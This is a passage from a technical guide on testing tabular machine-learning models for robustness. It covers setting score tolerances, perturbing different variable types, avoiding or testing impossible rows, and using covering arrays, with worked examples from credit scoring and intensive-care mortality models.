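Chen and Ye trained a model on public credit data with delays of 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days, and constrained it so that an extra delay could never lower the risk. An applicant with one delay of each length got a risk total of 3.9 (before conversion into a probability). Replacing the 30–59 day delay with a second one of 60–89 days lowered the total to 3.4, so an applicant who was already late could improve their score by waiting another month to pay. When Chen and Ye trained a model constrained so that replacing a shorter delay with a longer one could not lower the risk, the totals were 3.1 and 3.2. The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 80.0 and 80.2 per cent, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the fault.

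A limited-change requirement puts a bound δ on the score difference for input changes of up to h:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ h and all other inputs are the same

For instance, a tester might require that changing the latest bill by up to 3,000 dollars move the score by at most 0.025. Some testers prefer a limit per unit of input, L·|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, but tree-based models can't meet one because their scores have no maximum slope.

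The last kind concerns the decision. If eᵢ is the measurement error of input i, the requirement is that

f(x) and f(x′) are on the same side of t whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ eᵢ for every i

An applicant shouldn't lose a loan because of an error that nobody would notice, but no useful model can meet this requirement for every possible row. Suppose a model accepts one applicant and refuses another, and the two differ only in quantities that can change gradually, such as bills. If we change the first applicant's values into the second's in steps smaller than the measurement error, the decision has to flip at some step. The requirement therefore needs an exception, which can either allow a stated flip rate or exempt rows whose base scores are within some margin of the threshold.

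### Setting the tolerance

Regulators don't set tolerances, so the lender or hospital has to choose its own and be able to defend them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, states that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and that practices suited to one bank may be wrong for another.

An input change should be treated as no change if it is within measurement error. To estimate that error, the tester measures the same quantity twice in many cases and calculates the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, about 95 per cent of them will be within 1.96s of their mean. A hospital can use pairs of blood pressure readings taken a minute apart, and a lender can compare the bills in its database with the corrected versions.

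Training the same kind of model again with another random seed or a slightly different sample gives a different score for the same row, so the score has an error of its own. These differences can be large enough to change decisions. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* describes sets of five models produced by cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data. When the researchers used the highest of the five risks for each patient, they detected more than 90 per cent of the patients who died, but the false alert rate rose to about 3 to 1. If the five models had agreed closely, taking the highest risk would have made little difference.

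Retraining differences therefore give a lower limit for δ, since it makes little sense to reject a change smaller than the one caused by a new random seed. The cost of a changed decision gives an upper limit. To see how they fit together, take a lender with the following invented figures. It earns 2,300 dollars on a customer who repays and loses 7,700 on one who defaults. Lending to a customer whose probability of default is p then earns, on average,

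2,300(1 − p) − 7,700p = 2,300 − 10,000p

This is zero at p = 0.23, so the lender sets its threshold there. At p = 0.20 lending earns 300 dollars on average, so a wrong refusal costs 300. At p = 0.26 a wrong acceptance costs the same. If the lender wants no data error to cost it more than 300 dollars on average, a data error must not move the score by more than 0.03. (This assumes that the score for the correct data is the true probability.)

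The lender then trains five equally accurate models that differ only in their random seed. Among customers with scores near the threshold, one customer's score has a standard deviation of 0.008 across the models. The difference between two models' scores for the same customer has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.008, or 0.0113, and 95 per cent of the differences are within 1.96 × 0.0113, or 0.022. Any δ between 0.022 and 0.03 is defensible, and the lender picks 0.025. Finally, it compares 500 bills with their corrected versions and finds that the differences have a standard deviation of 1,500 dollars, so 95 per cent of them are within 2,940 dollars, or about 3,000.

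The lender can now require that changing the latest bill by up to 3,000 dollars, and updating any input calculated from it, moves no customer's score by more than 0.025. If the model meets this requirement, a decision can flip only when the base score is between 0.205 and 0.255, so the lender can send customers in that band to a credit officer. A customer whose score moves from 0.19 to 0.22 fails the test, even though the decision stays the same. The decision does flip when a score moves from 0.22 to 0.24, but that change is small enough to pass, and the officer handles the case.

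Sometimes the lower limit exceeds the upper one. If the standard deviation across models had been 0.02, the lower limit would have been 0.055, above the 0.03 that the lender can accept. Raising the tolerance to 0.055 would be a mistake, because the test would then be easier to pass for models whose training is more erratic. The lender could instead average the scores of five models, which would reduce the lower limit to about 0.025 if their errors are independent.

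### Models that respond too little

A model that gave every customer a score of 0.22 would be useless, yet it would meet all four kinds of requirement. For changes that ought to matter, the direction requirement therefore needs to include a minimum change in the score, such as f(x′) − f(x) ≥ m, or a level that the new score has to reach.

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (*Communications Medicine*, 2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of intensive care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They created 177,507 test cases by changing the records of a few real survivors with healthy vital signs to describe gravely ill patients. In most cases, several vital signs, such as blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature, stayed at dangerous levels for the whole 48 hours. In 12 cases,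 the patient got steadily worse along a path found by following the direction in which one model's error grew fastest. A model passed a case if its predicted risk was high enough to trigger an alert. The threshold was about 0.22 for the main models.

The table shows the share of dangerous cases that three models recognised. An LSTM is a neural network for sequential data, and the channel-wise version processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

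| Model | One vital sign at a dangerous level | Several at dangerous levels | Steadily worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

On average, the models recognised 36.5 per cent of cases with constantly dangerous values and 44 per cent of those with worsening values. The first figure implies that they missed 63.5 per cent, slightly less than the 66 per cent given in the paper's abstract. For rapid breathing, the channel-wise model gave an average risk of only 0.05. Newer transformer models reacted more strongly, but still missed dangerously slow breathing and high temperatures. When the researchers varied only tumour size, a separate model of five-year survival after breast cancer raised no alert at any size.

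These percentages depend on what Pias and colleagues counted as a correct response. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the other 177,489 from published ranges for vital signs. One abnormal vital sign may not put every patient's risk of death above 0.22, so some of the labels are open to dispute. The researchers accept that the results were poor partly because the cases came from very few patients and were far from the training data.

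Responses that went in the wrong direction are much harder to excuse, and a tester can call them failures without knowing the patients' true risk. In every case, logistic regression predicted a lower risk when all six vital signs were dangerously high than it did for the healthy starting patient. The LSTM predicted a better chance of survival for a patient with a severe brain injury than for one with a moderate injury, although the first patient had worse eye and motor responses and the same verbal response.

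For some vital signs, a direction requirement has to cover both high and low values. Temperatures of 34 °C and 41 °C are both dangerous, so the rule should be that predicted risk must not fall as temperature moves further from the normal range. Logistic regression can't meet this rule if temperature enters as a single number, because its output is monotone in each input.

Pias and colleagues warn that training a model to keep its response to each input small, a common way to protect it against noise, may make it even less sensitive to real changes in a patient's condition. A tester can check in advance whether a limit on the model's response conflicts with the minimum response required. Suppose the predicted risk must rise from 0.02 to at least 0.22 when a patient's temperature falls from 37 to 34 °C. The risk must then rise by an average of at least about 0.067 per degree, so a limit of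 0.05 per degree would rule out the required response.

### When a large response is right

The defence of the credit model's jump is that a late payment is a real signal of default. This is a good argument against applying one limit to every input, but it doesn't show that the jump is the right size.

Outcomes for similar customers can help settle that. The lender finds customers who had a good record until a recent two-month delay, and counts how many defaulted. If 70 out of 200 did, the default rate is 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 28 to 42 per cent. A perturbed score in that range is justified however far it is from the base score. A score of 0.10 would mean the model responded too little, and 0.60 would mean it responded too much.

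This works only where there are enough similar customers. Chen and Ye construct an example in which no customer in the data has had both a long delay and a short one. A simple additive model fits the existing customers perfectly, but it assigns a default risk of 0.5 to that missing combination and only 0.4 to the worse record of two long delays. No outcome data could have exposed the error, so the requirement has to come from someone's judgement about which record is worse.

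A lender may also be forbidden to use a real signal. Adel and colleagues examined data on bank customers in which women made up 56 per cent of those who left the bank and 43 per cent of those who stayed. They then generated artificial customers and found almost the same split, but this is weak confirmation because the generator had learned from the same data. If the law or the lender's own policy forbids using sex, the no-change requirement applies however well sex predicts default.

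Repayment records can also contain mistakes. The model receives the same row whether a customer paid two months late or a clerk entered the wrong code, so no stability requirement can make its output change a lot for the real delay and not at all for the mistake. If such mistakes are common, the lender has to check the entry before refusing anyone because of it.

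## Choose the rows, the variables and the size of the changes

The lender has decided that a $3,000 change in the latest bill may move a score by at most 0.025. It still has to choose whose bills to change, which other variables to test, and how large to make each change.

### Which rows to start from

To estimate how often a model will fail in use, the tester needs a random sample of the cases the model will handle. A lender would sample recent applications rather than the rows used to train the model.

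A random sample contains few rows from small groups, though. If 5 per cent of customers are under 25, a sample of 2,000 has about 100 of them. The tester can instead divide the customers into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and draw a random sample of any size from each. One stratum can be the customers who score near the decision threshold, because a small change is most likely to flip their decisions.

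Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lender has a threshold of 0.23 and can test 2,000 base rows. It changes each customer's latest bill once, by a random amount of up to 3,000 dollars, and counts the flips.

| Stratum | Share of customers | Rows tested | Rows that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score between 0.205 and 0.255 | 8% | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Under 25, any other score | 4% | 400 | 12 | 3% |
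| Everyone else | 88% | 800 | 8 | 1% |

Of the 2,000 rows, 220 flip, or 11 per cent. This greatly overstates the rate among customers, because the first stratum supplies 40 per cent of the sample but only 8 per cent of the customers. To correct for this, the lender multiplies each stratum's flip rate by its share of customers:

0.08 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.03

So about 3 per cent of customers would flip. The lender can get the same figure by weighting each row by its stratum's share of customers divided by the stratum's share of the sample, which gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.2. To get a rate for everyone under 25, it applies the same weights to all the under-25s in the sample, including those in the first stratum.

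A drawback of oversampling is that a few more or fewer flips in the last stratum would change the estimate noticeably, since the eight found there account for almost a third of the 3 per cent. Any confidence interval has to allow for this. The 20 flips outside the first stratum are also the most serious, because a score that starts outside the band has to move by more than 0.025 to cross the threshold, which breaks the lender's requirement.

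The lender can add extreme rows, such as the oldest customers or those with the largest limits, but must leave them out of this calculation because it didn't draw them at random. Extreme rows can expose a failure, but they may miss the largest responses. In a second notebook on the same credit data, Hall (2019) varied the latest repayment status of eleven customers, picked by score as in the first notebook. The score changed most for the customer at the 90th percentile, a woman of 24 who was two months late. It fell from 0.595 to 0.151 with the best status. The highest-scored customer still scored 0.785 with that status.

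### How to change each type of variable

Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, set out a method for the American bank Wells Fargo and tried it on the same Taiwanese data. For numeric variables, they add random noise. The change to variable j in row i is

Δxᵢⱼ = εᵢⱼ · b · σⱼ

where σⱼ is the variable's standard deviation and b, the "budget", is a small percentage. The ε values come from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and they have the same correlations as the variables themselves, so when one month's bill goes up the others tend to go up too. If a value leaves the range found in the data, the method moves it back to the nearest end.

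The latest bill has a standard deviation of 73,636 dollars, so a budget of 2 per cent gives changes with a standard deviation of about 1,470 dollars, close to the data error of 1,500 dollars in the lender's example. A budget of 5 per cent gives about 3,680 dollars, which is more than the latest bill of a quarter of the customers. The researchers therefore also offer "adaptive" noise. They sort the values of each variable into bins, measure the spread within each bin, and use less noise where the values are close together.

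A single budget for all variables is convenient, but there's no reason to expect bills, ages and credit limits to be wrong by the same fraction of their standard deviations. If the tester has measured the data error of a variable, the measured error is a better guide to the size of the change.

Variables with whole-number values need more care. The researchers round the perturbed value, so any change smaller than 0.5 disappears. The latest repayment status has a standard deviation of only 1.12, so a budget of 5 per cent gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.056. A change of 0.5 would be almost nine standard deviations from zero, and a sweep could run the model a million times without ever changing its most important input. The researchers avoided this by increasing the noise for such variables. Testers should also count how many copies differ from their base rows.

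For ordered categories, Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, leave the value unchanged with probability 1 − ξ. Otherwise they move it to another category, with a probability proportional to e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the two. If λ is 1 and d counts steps, a move of one step is about 2.7 times as likely as a move of two. For unordered categories, all the alternatives are equally likely. They designed the method for choosing between medical models that perform about equally well. They make the same number of copies of every patient, so that all patients count equally, then score each model on many perturbed data sets and compare, for example, the 25th percentiles of those scores. Unlike the Wells Fargo method, theirs changes every variable independently.

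The Wells Fargo researchers are wary of changing categories, since switching is rarely a small change. When they do it, they use a "pseudo-distance", which treats two categories as close if their customers default at similar rates. They rescale the distances so that the largest for each variable is 1, then add them across variables. A row may move only to a combination of categories that exists in the training data, and only if the total distance is at most the budget times the number of variables.

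In the main experiment, the budget for sex, education and marital status was 0.2, so the total distance could be at most 0.6. If the three variables have equal weight, nobody's recorded sex could change, because that has a distance of 1, and nobody could go from single to married, because that has a distance of 0.97. The default rates of single and married people differ by only 2.3 percentage points (21.2 and 23.5 per cent), but the rescaling turned this small difference into a large distance.

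The researchers also suggest giving important variables more weight, so that they change less often. I'd be reluctant to do that in a stability test, because it means testing the model least where its score is most sensitive.

For a fairness requirement, a sweep can try every combination of categories, so the tester doesn't need to set a distance. In the Wells Fargo version of the data, sex has two categories, education four and marital status three, which gives each customer only 23 alternative combinations.

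### What the Wells Fargo method found

Prakash R and colleagues made 100 perturbed copies of each test customer. For each customer they took the differences between the perturbed scores and the base score, squared them, averaged them over the K copies and took the square root:

rPPVᵢ = √( Σₖ (f(xᵢₖ) − f(xᵢ))² / K )

The average of this over all customers is the average root perturbed prediction volatility (ArPPV). The models compared were a generalised linear model (GLM), a boosted-tree model and a neural network. The table gives the results for numeric variables with a budget of 5 per cent.

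| Model | Test AUC | Raw noise, correlated | Raw noise, independent | Adaptive noise, correlated | Adaptive noise, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 | 0.139 |

These are probably not changes in probability, since a typical change of 0.4 after a little noise would make any of the models useless. The comparisons are more informative than the values themselves. Raw noise gave results at least three times as high as adaptive noise, a much bigger difference than any between the models. Correlated noise gave higher results than independent noise because related variables, such as the six bills, moved together and their effects added up.

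The ranking also depended on which variables changed. The boosted trees were the least stable model when only numeric variables changed, but the most stable when only categorical variables did. When all variables changed, the neural network was the least stable. The researchers preferred the boosted trees, which still had the highest AUC on the perturbed data. They consider ArPPV more useful for comparing models than for judging one alone, because it has no upper limit.

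An average can hide a small group of very unstable customers, so the researchers added a local diagnosis. They took the 10 per cent of customers with the highest rPPV and looked for variables whose values were distributed differently in this group. Their measure was the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (u − v) · ln(u/v)

where u and v are the shares of the unstable customers and of the others who fall in a given bin. For the boosted trees with raw noise, the PSI was 1.51 for the latest bill and 0.03 for age. For some repayment variables it was infinite, which sounds alarming but only means that a bin was empty in one group. For the April repayment status, the culprit was the "five months late" bin, which held 0.02 per cent of the other customers and none of the unstable ones. Without that bin, the index is about 0.85.

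They then changed the suspect variables one at a time and plotted the average score against each. A steep but smooth rise in the score may reflect a real signal. The boosted trees' curve for the latest bill was jagged and repeatedly changed direction, which is much harder to justify.

### When a change creates an impossible person

Changing one variable and leaving the rest unchanged can produce a row that could not describe a real person. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the examples of a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic and a birth date after graduation. The model still returns a score, but it has to extrapolate from data that contain nothing similar.

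Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show how this goes wrong. They generated 200 points with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9 and an output that depended only on the first, then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Almost no points had a high first input and a low second input, so the leaves covering that corner took their predictions from points at one end of the data or the other. Some trees therefore predicted a high output there and others a low one. Moving a point into the corner by lowering its second input changed the prediction, although that input had no effect on the true output.

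The damage can be much worse in models that don't just average past outcomes. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interactions to house prices in Boston, measured in thousands of dollars. The model predicted a price of 6.0 for one house, but as low as −1,000 for some artificial versions of it. When they shuffled one variable, the share of land zoned for large lots, among the houses, the model's squared error rose by about 220. It rose by only 0.72 when they allowed only changes consistent with the other variables.

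A tester shouldn't dismiss such responses as artefacts, because the model does produce them. But they affect customers only if such rows can reach the model.

### Three ways to avoid impossible rows

The tester can set constraints that every row must meet, and reject or repair any row that breaks them. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* for a model that detects attacks on computer networks. They took 1,000 random rows and used several methods to search for changes that would alter the model's prediction. Without constraints, one method succeeded for 81.8 per cent of the rows, but it put values of up to 247,739 into columns that can only hold 0 or 1. With constraints, it succeeded for 42.9 per cent.

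Their tool gives invalid rows very little weight, which cut the 81.8 per cent to 0.12. It also scores the model's robustness from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 13 against the valid changes and 73 against the mostly invalid ones. The second score is high because the tool discounted nearly all the successful attacks, and Silva and colleagues warn that such a score could mislead a user into trusting the model. Invalid tests should count as skipped rather than as evidence that the model is robust.

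Rules take up experts' time, and they can be wrong. A seemingly obvious rule, that nobody can be two months late in September without having been late in August, would reject the 24-year-old in Hall's notebook, who has a status of 2 for September and 0 for each of the five months before. Testers should therefore run every rule on the real data first and find out why it rejects any customers.

**Conditional sampling.** The tester can draw the new value from those that are plausible given the rest of the row, instead of writing rules. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each variable to a normal distribution, keeping the order of its values. They predict the chosen variable from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, add them to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. The new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula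 describes the dependence between variables, which roughly means that the converted variables are jointly normal. *xplainfi* (2026) describes software with a sampler for tables that mix numbers and categories. It can, for example, draw a new body mass for a penguin given its island and other measurements.

Conditional sampling requires an additional model that somebody has to validate, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. It also makes the test milder because the variables change less. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of ρ, fixing one reduces the standard deviation of the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its original value. For a correlation of 0.95 that is 31 per cent, so a bill that closely follows last month's bill will vary much less once last month's is fixed.

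**Staying near observed data.** A simpler method is to take the new value from similar rows. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) compared drawing values from the 20, 50 or 200 nearest neighbours with drawing them from all rows. Agreement between the two methods' rankings of variable importance, where 1 means identical, was 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices. The paper treats the methods as answering different questions, one about the model's response to a change and the other about effects within the data. It recommends reporting both when variables are strongly correlated.

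*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) goes further and uses only observed rows. This rules out impossible customers, but the tester can no longer change one variable while holding the rest fixed. Two real customers with different repayment records probably differ in their bills and limits too, so the tester can't attribute the difference in their scores to repayment alone.

For the lender's bill requirement, a few rules and small correlated changes are probably enough. Conditional sampling is more useful for large changes, where independent noise would soon produce combinations of values unlike those in the data.

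### Why impossible rows still need testing

All three methods assume that the model will receive sensible rows, but data errors often break the relationships these methods preserve. For example, a clerk who mistakenly adds a zero to one bill leaves the other five unchanged. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) lists missing values and outliers among the common faults of industrial data. Applicants may also lie, and Hall searched for rows that a fraudster could use to get credit.

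Rows that are impossible today may also become common later. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) criticizes most studies of attacks on financial models for assuming a single, unchanging distribution of data. To prepare for a recession, Hall raised the latest repayment status to 10, above the data's maximum of 8. The average score was 0.557 for every status from 2 up. Hall found this reasonable, but suggested referring customers more than two months late to a human because the data contain so few of them.

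Hall also scored a million random rows, with values up to a third beyond the recorded ranges. The rows covered far less of the input space than a million independently generated rows would have, because the code resets the random number generator before filling each column, giving every column the same sequence of random fractions. In the first row, for example, the credit limit, the age and all six repayment statuses are 93 per cent of the way along their ranges. Before Hall deleted some values to make a second version, all million rows lay on one straight line through the input space. A table of correlations between the generated columns would have revealed the mistake.

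The most worrying result came from a much simpler test, in which Hall deleted the latest repayment status. These are the average scores when every test customer has the same entry:

| Latest repayment status | Average score |
|---|---|
| Missing | 0.165 |
| −2 (the best status) | 0.165 |
| −1 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.557 |

The model gives a missing status the same average risk as the best status, −2. The scores also match for each of the eleven customers whom Hall examined individually, which suggests that the trees send a missing status down the same branches as −2. If the entry for the 24-year-old who was two months late were missing, her score would fall from 0.595 to 0.151, and she would get the loan at a threshold of 0.23.

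None of the 30,000 customers has a missing value, so a sweep that used only observed values would not have found this. The constraints on the model did not prevent it either. Hall had forced the score to rise with later payments, and it did so in every test, but a missing value cannot be ranked as earlier or later.

Impossible and missing inputs need their own requirement, and the tester should report their results separately from the failure rate for ordinary customers. The lender might require the system to reject these rows or send them to a credit officer, whatever the model's score. Hall also suggests deleting some values during training to make the model rely less on the latest repayment status, but that would not determine how to score a missing entry. If the deletions are random, the model learns the risk of customers whose status went missing by chance, and this estimate is too low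 for customers who hide a late payment.

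## Cover combinations of variables without trying them all

Hall found the problem with missing repayment statuses by changing a single variable. Other problems appear only when several variables change together. If n variables can each take v values, there are vⁿ combinations, so four variables with ten values each have 10,000. With ten values each, the credit model's 23 inputs have 10²³ combinations, and running them all for a single customer would take about three trillion years at a thousand runs a second.

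Limiting each input to two values still leaves too many combinations to run. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good Practice in Sensitivity Analysis for Metrology*, point out that with a high and a low value for each of N inputs, testing one input at a time takes 2N runs, while testing every combination takes 2^N. For 23 inputs, that is 46 runs versus 8,388,608. Running every combination for each of the 8,940 test customers would take more than two years.

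### A grid around one customer

A full grid is practical for a few variables. In the second notebook, Hall built one around the 24-year-old woman who was two months late and had a score of 0.595. Hall picked the four variables with the most extreme effects on individual scores: the repayment statuses for September and July and the amounts paid in September and August. Each took ten equally spaced values, from the lowest in the test data to the highest and up to 10 per cent beyond. The woman's other 19 inputs stayed the same.

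The 10,000 scores ranged from 0.027 to 0.609, whereas changing only her latest repayment status had never taken the score below 0.151. Hall had earlier concluded that strong interactions between the latest repayment status and other variables were unlikely, because plots of the score against that status had similar shapes for eleven customers. But on the grid, the latest repayment status and the two payments did seem to interact.

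But most of that grid describes unrealistic customers. Its September payments started at 0 and rose in steps of about 106,000 dollars, and its August payments rose in steps of about 147,000. Three-quarters of the customers in the data paid no more than 5,006 dollars in September. This customer had a credit limit of 40,000 and a latest bill of 19,012, yet 9,900 of her 10,000 copies paid more than 100,000 dollars in at least one month. Hall recognised this problem and suggested removing the interaction from the model. Equal steps suit a variable whose values are spread evenly. Payments aren't, so it is better to choose values that divide the customers into equal groups, such as 1,000, 2,100 and 5,006 dollars, which split the September payments into quarters.

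Equal steps also work poorly for categorical variables. The values for repayment status jumped from 1.43 to 2.64, skipping 2, the customer's actual status. That did little harm, because the average score is about 0.557 for both 2 and 3. Hall used ten values for sex in another grid of 10,000 combinations, which covered age, sex, education and marital status. Two sexes, four levels of education, three marital statuses and ten ages would have made only 240 combinations. The code ran this grid on the customer at the 80th percentile of scores, but the commentary describes the customer at the 70th.

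For each pair of variables in the first grid, Hall plotted the highest score over all values of the other two. He concluded that low payments "alone" could lead to high scores. The plots can't show that, because the highest score for any pair of payments comes from a copy with bad repayment statuses. To isolate the effect of the payments, the tester has to hold the statuses at the customer's own values.

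Hall also didn't need 10,000 runs to find the range of scores, because Hall had constrained this model to be monotone in all 23 inputs. Two opposite corners of the grid therefore give the exact lowest and highest scores. The lowest must occur with the best statuses and the largest payments, and the highest with the worst statuses and no payments. This matches the rows that Hall printed, where those with the lowest score have both statuses at −2.2 and payments in the hundreds of thousands, and those with the highest have statuses above 5 and no payments. These rows have the same scores as the corners because the trees' scores don't change between thresholds. The other 9,998 runs can only show how the score changes between the two extremes.

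### Designs that vary every input

To vary all 23 inputs, the tester can try only a sample of the combinations. The simplest way to sample is to draw a random fraction between 0 and 1 for each variable in each test, then convert each fraction to the value below which that share of customers falls. For the September payment, 0.5 becomes 2,100 dollars. If the draws are independent and no test fails, the 3/n bound applies to the failure rate among combinations drawn this way.

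Random draws leave gaps, however. If a tester divides a variable's range into 1,000 equal slices and draws 1,000 values at random, about 37 per cent of the slices will stay empty. A Latin hypercube fills every slice exactly once. For n tests, the tester lists the slices from 1 to n for each variable, shuffles each list separately, and reads across the lists to get the tests. Here are five tests of two variables:

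| Test | Slice of variable 1 | Slice of variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |

A full grid on the same slices would take 25 tests. But a Latin hypercube guarantees an even spread only for each variable separately. If the tester shuffled both lists the same way, every slice would still contain a test, but all the tests would lie on a diagonal.

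Low-discrepancy sequences are designed to spread points evenly across several variables together. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes in the space, between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume. The Halton sequence is a simple example. For the first variable, the tester writes the number of the test in binary, reverses the digits and puts them after the binary point. Tests 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 10 and 11 in binary, which become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.11, or 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Each new test falls in a gap between earlier ones. The second variable uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the primes. The tester can stop or continue after any test, whereas a standard Latin hypercube fixes the number of tests in advance.

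The Halton sequence can cover combinations poorly when there are many variables. The 22nd and 23rd variables use bases 79 and 83, so in test i of the first 78, their fractions are i/79 and i/83. These 78 pairs of fractions lie on a straight line. Scrambling the digits at random breaks up this pattern. Sobol' sequences, which Venton and Wright use alongside Latin hypercubes, avoid large bases by using base 2 for every variable, but with few tests they can also leave visible patterns in some pairs of variables.

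### Covering arrays

None of these designs guarantees that a particular pair of values will occur together. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t variables occurs at least once, where t is called the array's strength. An array of strength 2, also called pairwise, therefore includes every pair of values.

A small array is easy to build by hand. For example, three variables of the credit model can each have an ordinary and a riskier value: the latest payment is on time or two months late, the credit limit is 200,000 or 40,000 dollars, and the latest bill is 5,000 or 30,000 dollars. This gives eight possible combinations. The array starts with the four combinations of payment and limit, since it needs all of them. The bill is then large if exactly one of the other two variables has its riskier value, and small otherwise.

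| Test | Latest payment | Credit limit | Latest bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | On time | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | Two months late | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | Two months late | 40,000 | 5,000 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. If the model gives a score of 0.8 to every customer with a late payment and a limit under 50,000, as in the earlier example, test 4 will show it. If the score also requires a large bill, all four tests will miss it, because none has all three riskier values.

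For larger arrays, testers use software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the sizes of arrays produced by the institute's own tool. These are the numbers of tests for variables with ten values each:

| Variables | All combinations | Every pair | Every three | Every four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
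| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 172 | 2,367 | 29,231 |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 199 | 3,000 | 40,233 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 215 | 3,463 | 48,374 |
| 25 | 10²⁵ | 229 | 3,823 | 54,856 |

An array for 25 variables also works for 23, because the tester can delete two columns. So if each of the credit model's 23 variables has ten values, 229 tests are enough to cover all 25,300 pairs of values. Each test covers 253 of these pairs, one for every pair of variables. Running the array on all 8,940 test customers would take about two million runs, or 34 minutes at a thousand runs a second.

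The size grows slowly with the number of variables, and a short argument shows why. A random test contains a given combination of t values with probability 1/v^t, so N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. There are C(n, t) · v^t such combinations, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the n variables. The expected number that N random tests miss is therefore

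C(n, t) · v^t · (1 − 1/v^t)^N

If this is below 1, at least one set of N tests must cover every combination. This is the case when N is more than about v^t · ln(C(n, t) · v^t). The number of variables, n, appears only inside the logarithm, so for a fixed number of values the size grows roughly as v^t · log n. Adding variables therefore requires few extra tests, but raising the strength, t, by one multiplies the number of tests by about v, which is ten in the table.

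A covering array tests only the values the tester has chosen, so it can miss a jump between two of them. It must also leave out impossible combinations. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One rule excludes a particular browser on Linux with a local network, which leaves 34 of the 36 combinations. Nine tests cover every valid pair of values. A lender could likewise exclude bills far above the credit limit.

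### How many variables a failure involves

The right strength depends on how many variables have to take particular values together before something goes wrong. NIST began studying this for ordinary software in 1999. Kuhn and colleagues give the cumulative percentage of failures that involve at most a given number of variables:

| Variables involved | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security | Collision avoidance |
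|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* traces the medical figures to a study of 15 years of product recalls. The collision-avoidance figures come from errors that researchers planted in the software, while the other failures occurred naturally. Kuhn and colleagues also looked at 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, of which 93 per cent involved one variable and none involved more than three. A later tutorial by SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, added data from MySQL, Apache and other systems and still reported no failure involving more than six variables.

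Pairwise testing would therefore have missed only 3 per cent of the failures in medical devices, but 38 per cent in network security and almost half in collision avoidance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six variables and describes this as "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason" and gives no guarantee of finding every defect. One reason for caution is that the table contains only failures that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. A failure that needs ten particular values at once would rarely occur, so it would rarely appear in the table.

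Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures involve few variables because programmers write simple conditions. In avionics software, 74 per cent of 7,685 branching conditions used a single variable and 99.8 per cent used at most six, although one used 19. In most of the systems in the table, failures involved more variables than these figures would suggest. The exception was the NASA database, whose failures were recorded during development. Testing and use probably remove the simple faults first, so the faults left in a released system tend to involve more variables.

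### Whether learned models follow the pattern

The explanation based on programmers' habits doesn't apply to a model trained by an algorithm. Hall let the trees in the second notebook grow to a depth of 15, so a single path can contain 15 splits before it reaches a score. Some of these splits will use the same variable, but a path can still depend on far more variables than a typical condition in a program.

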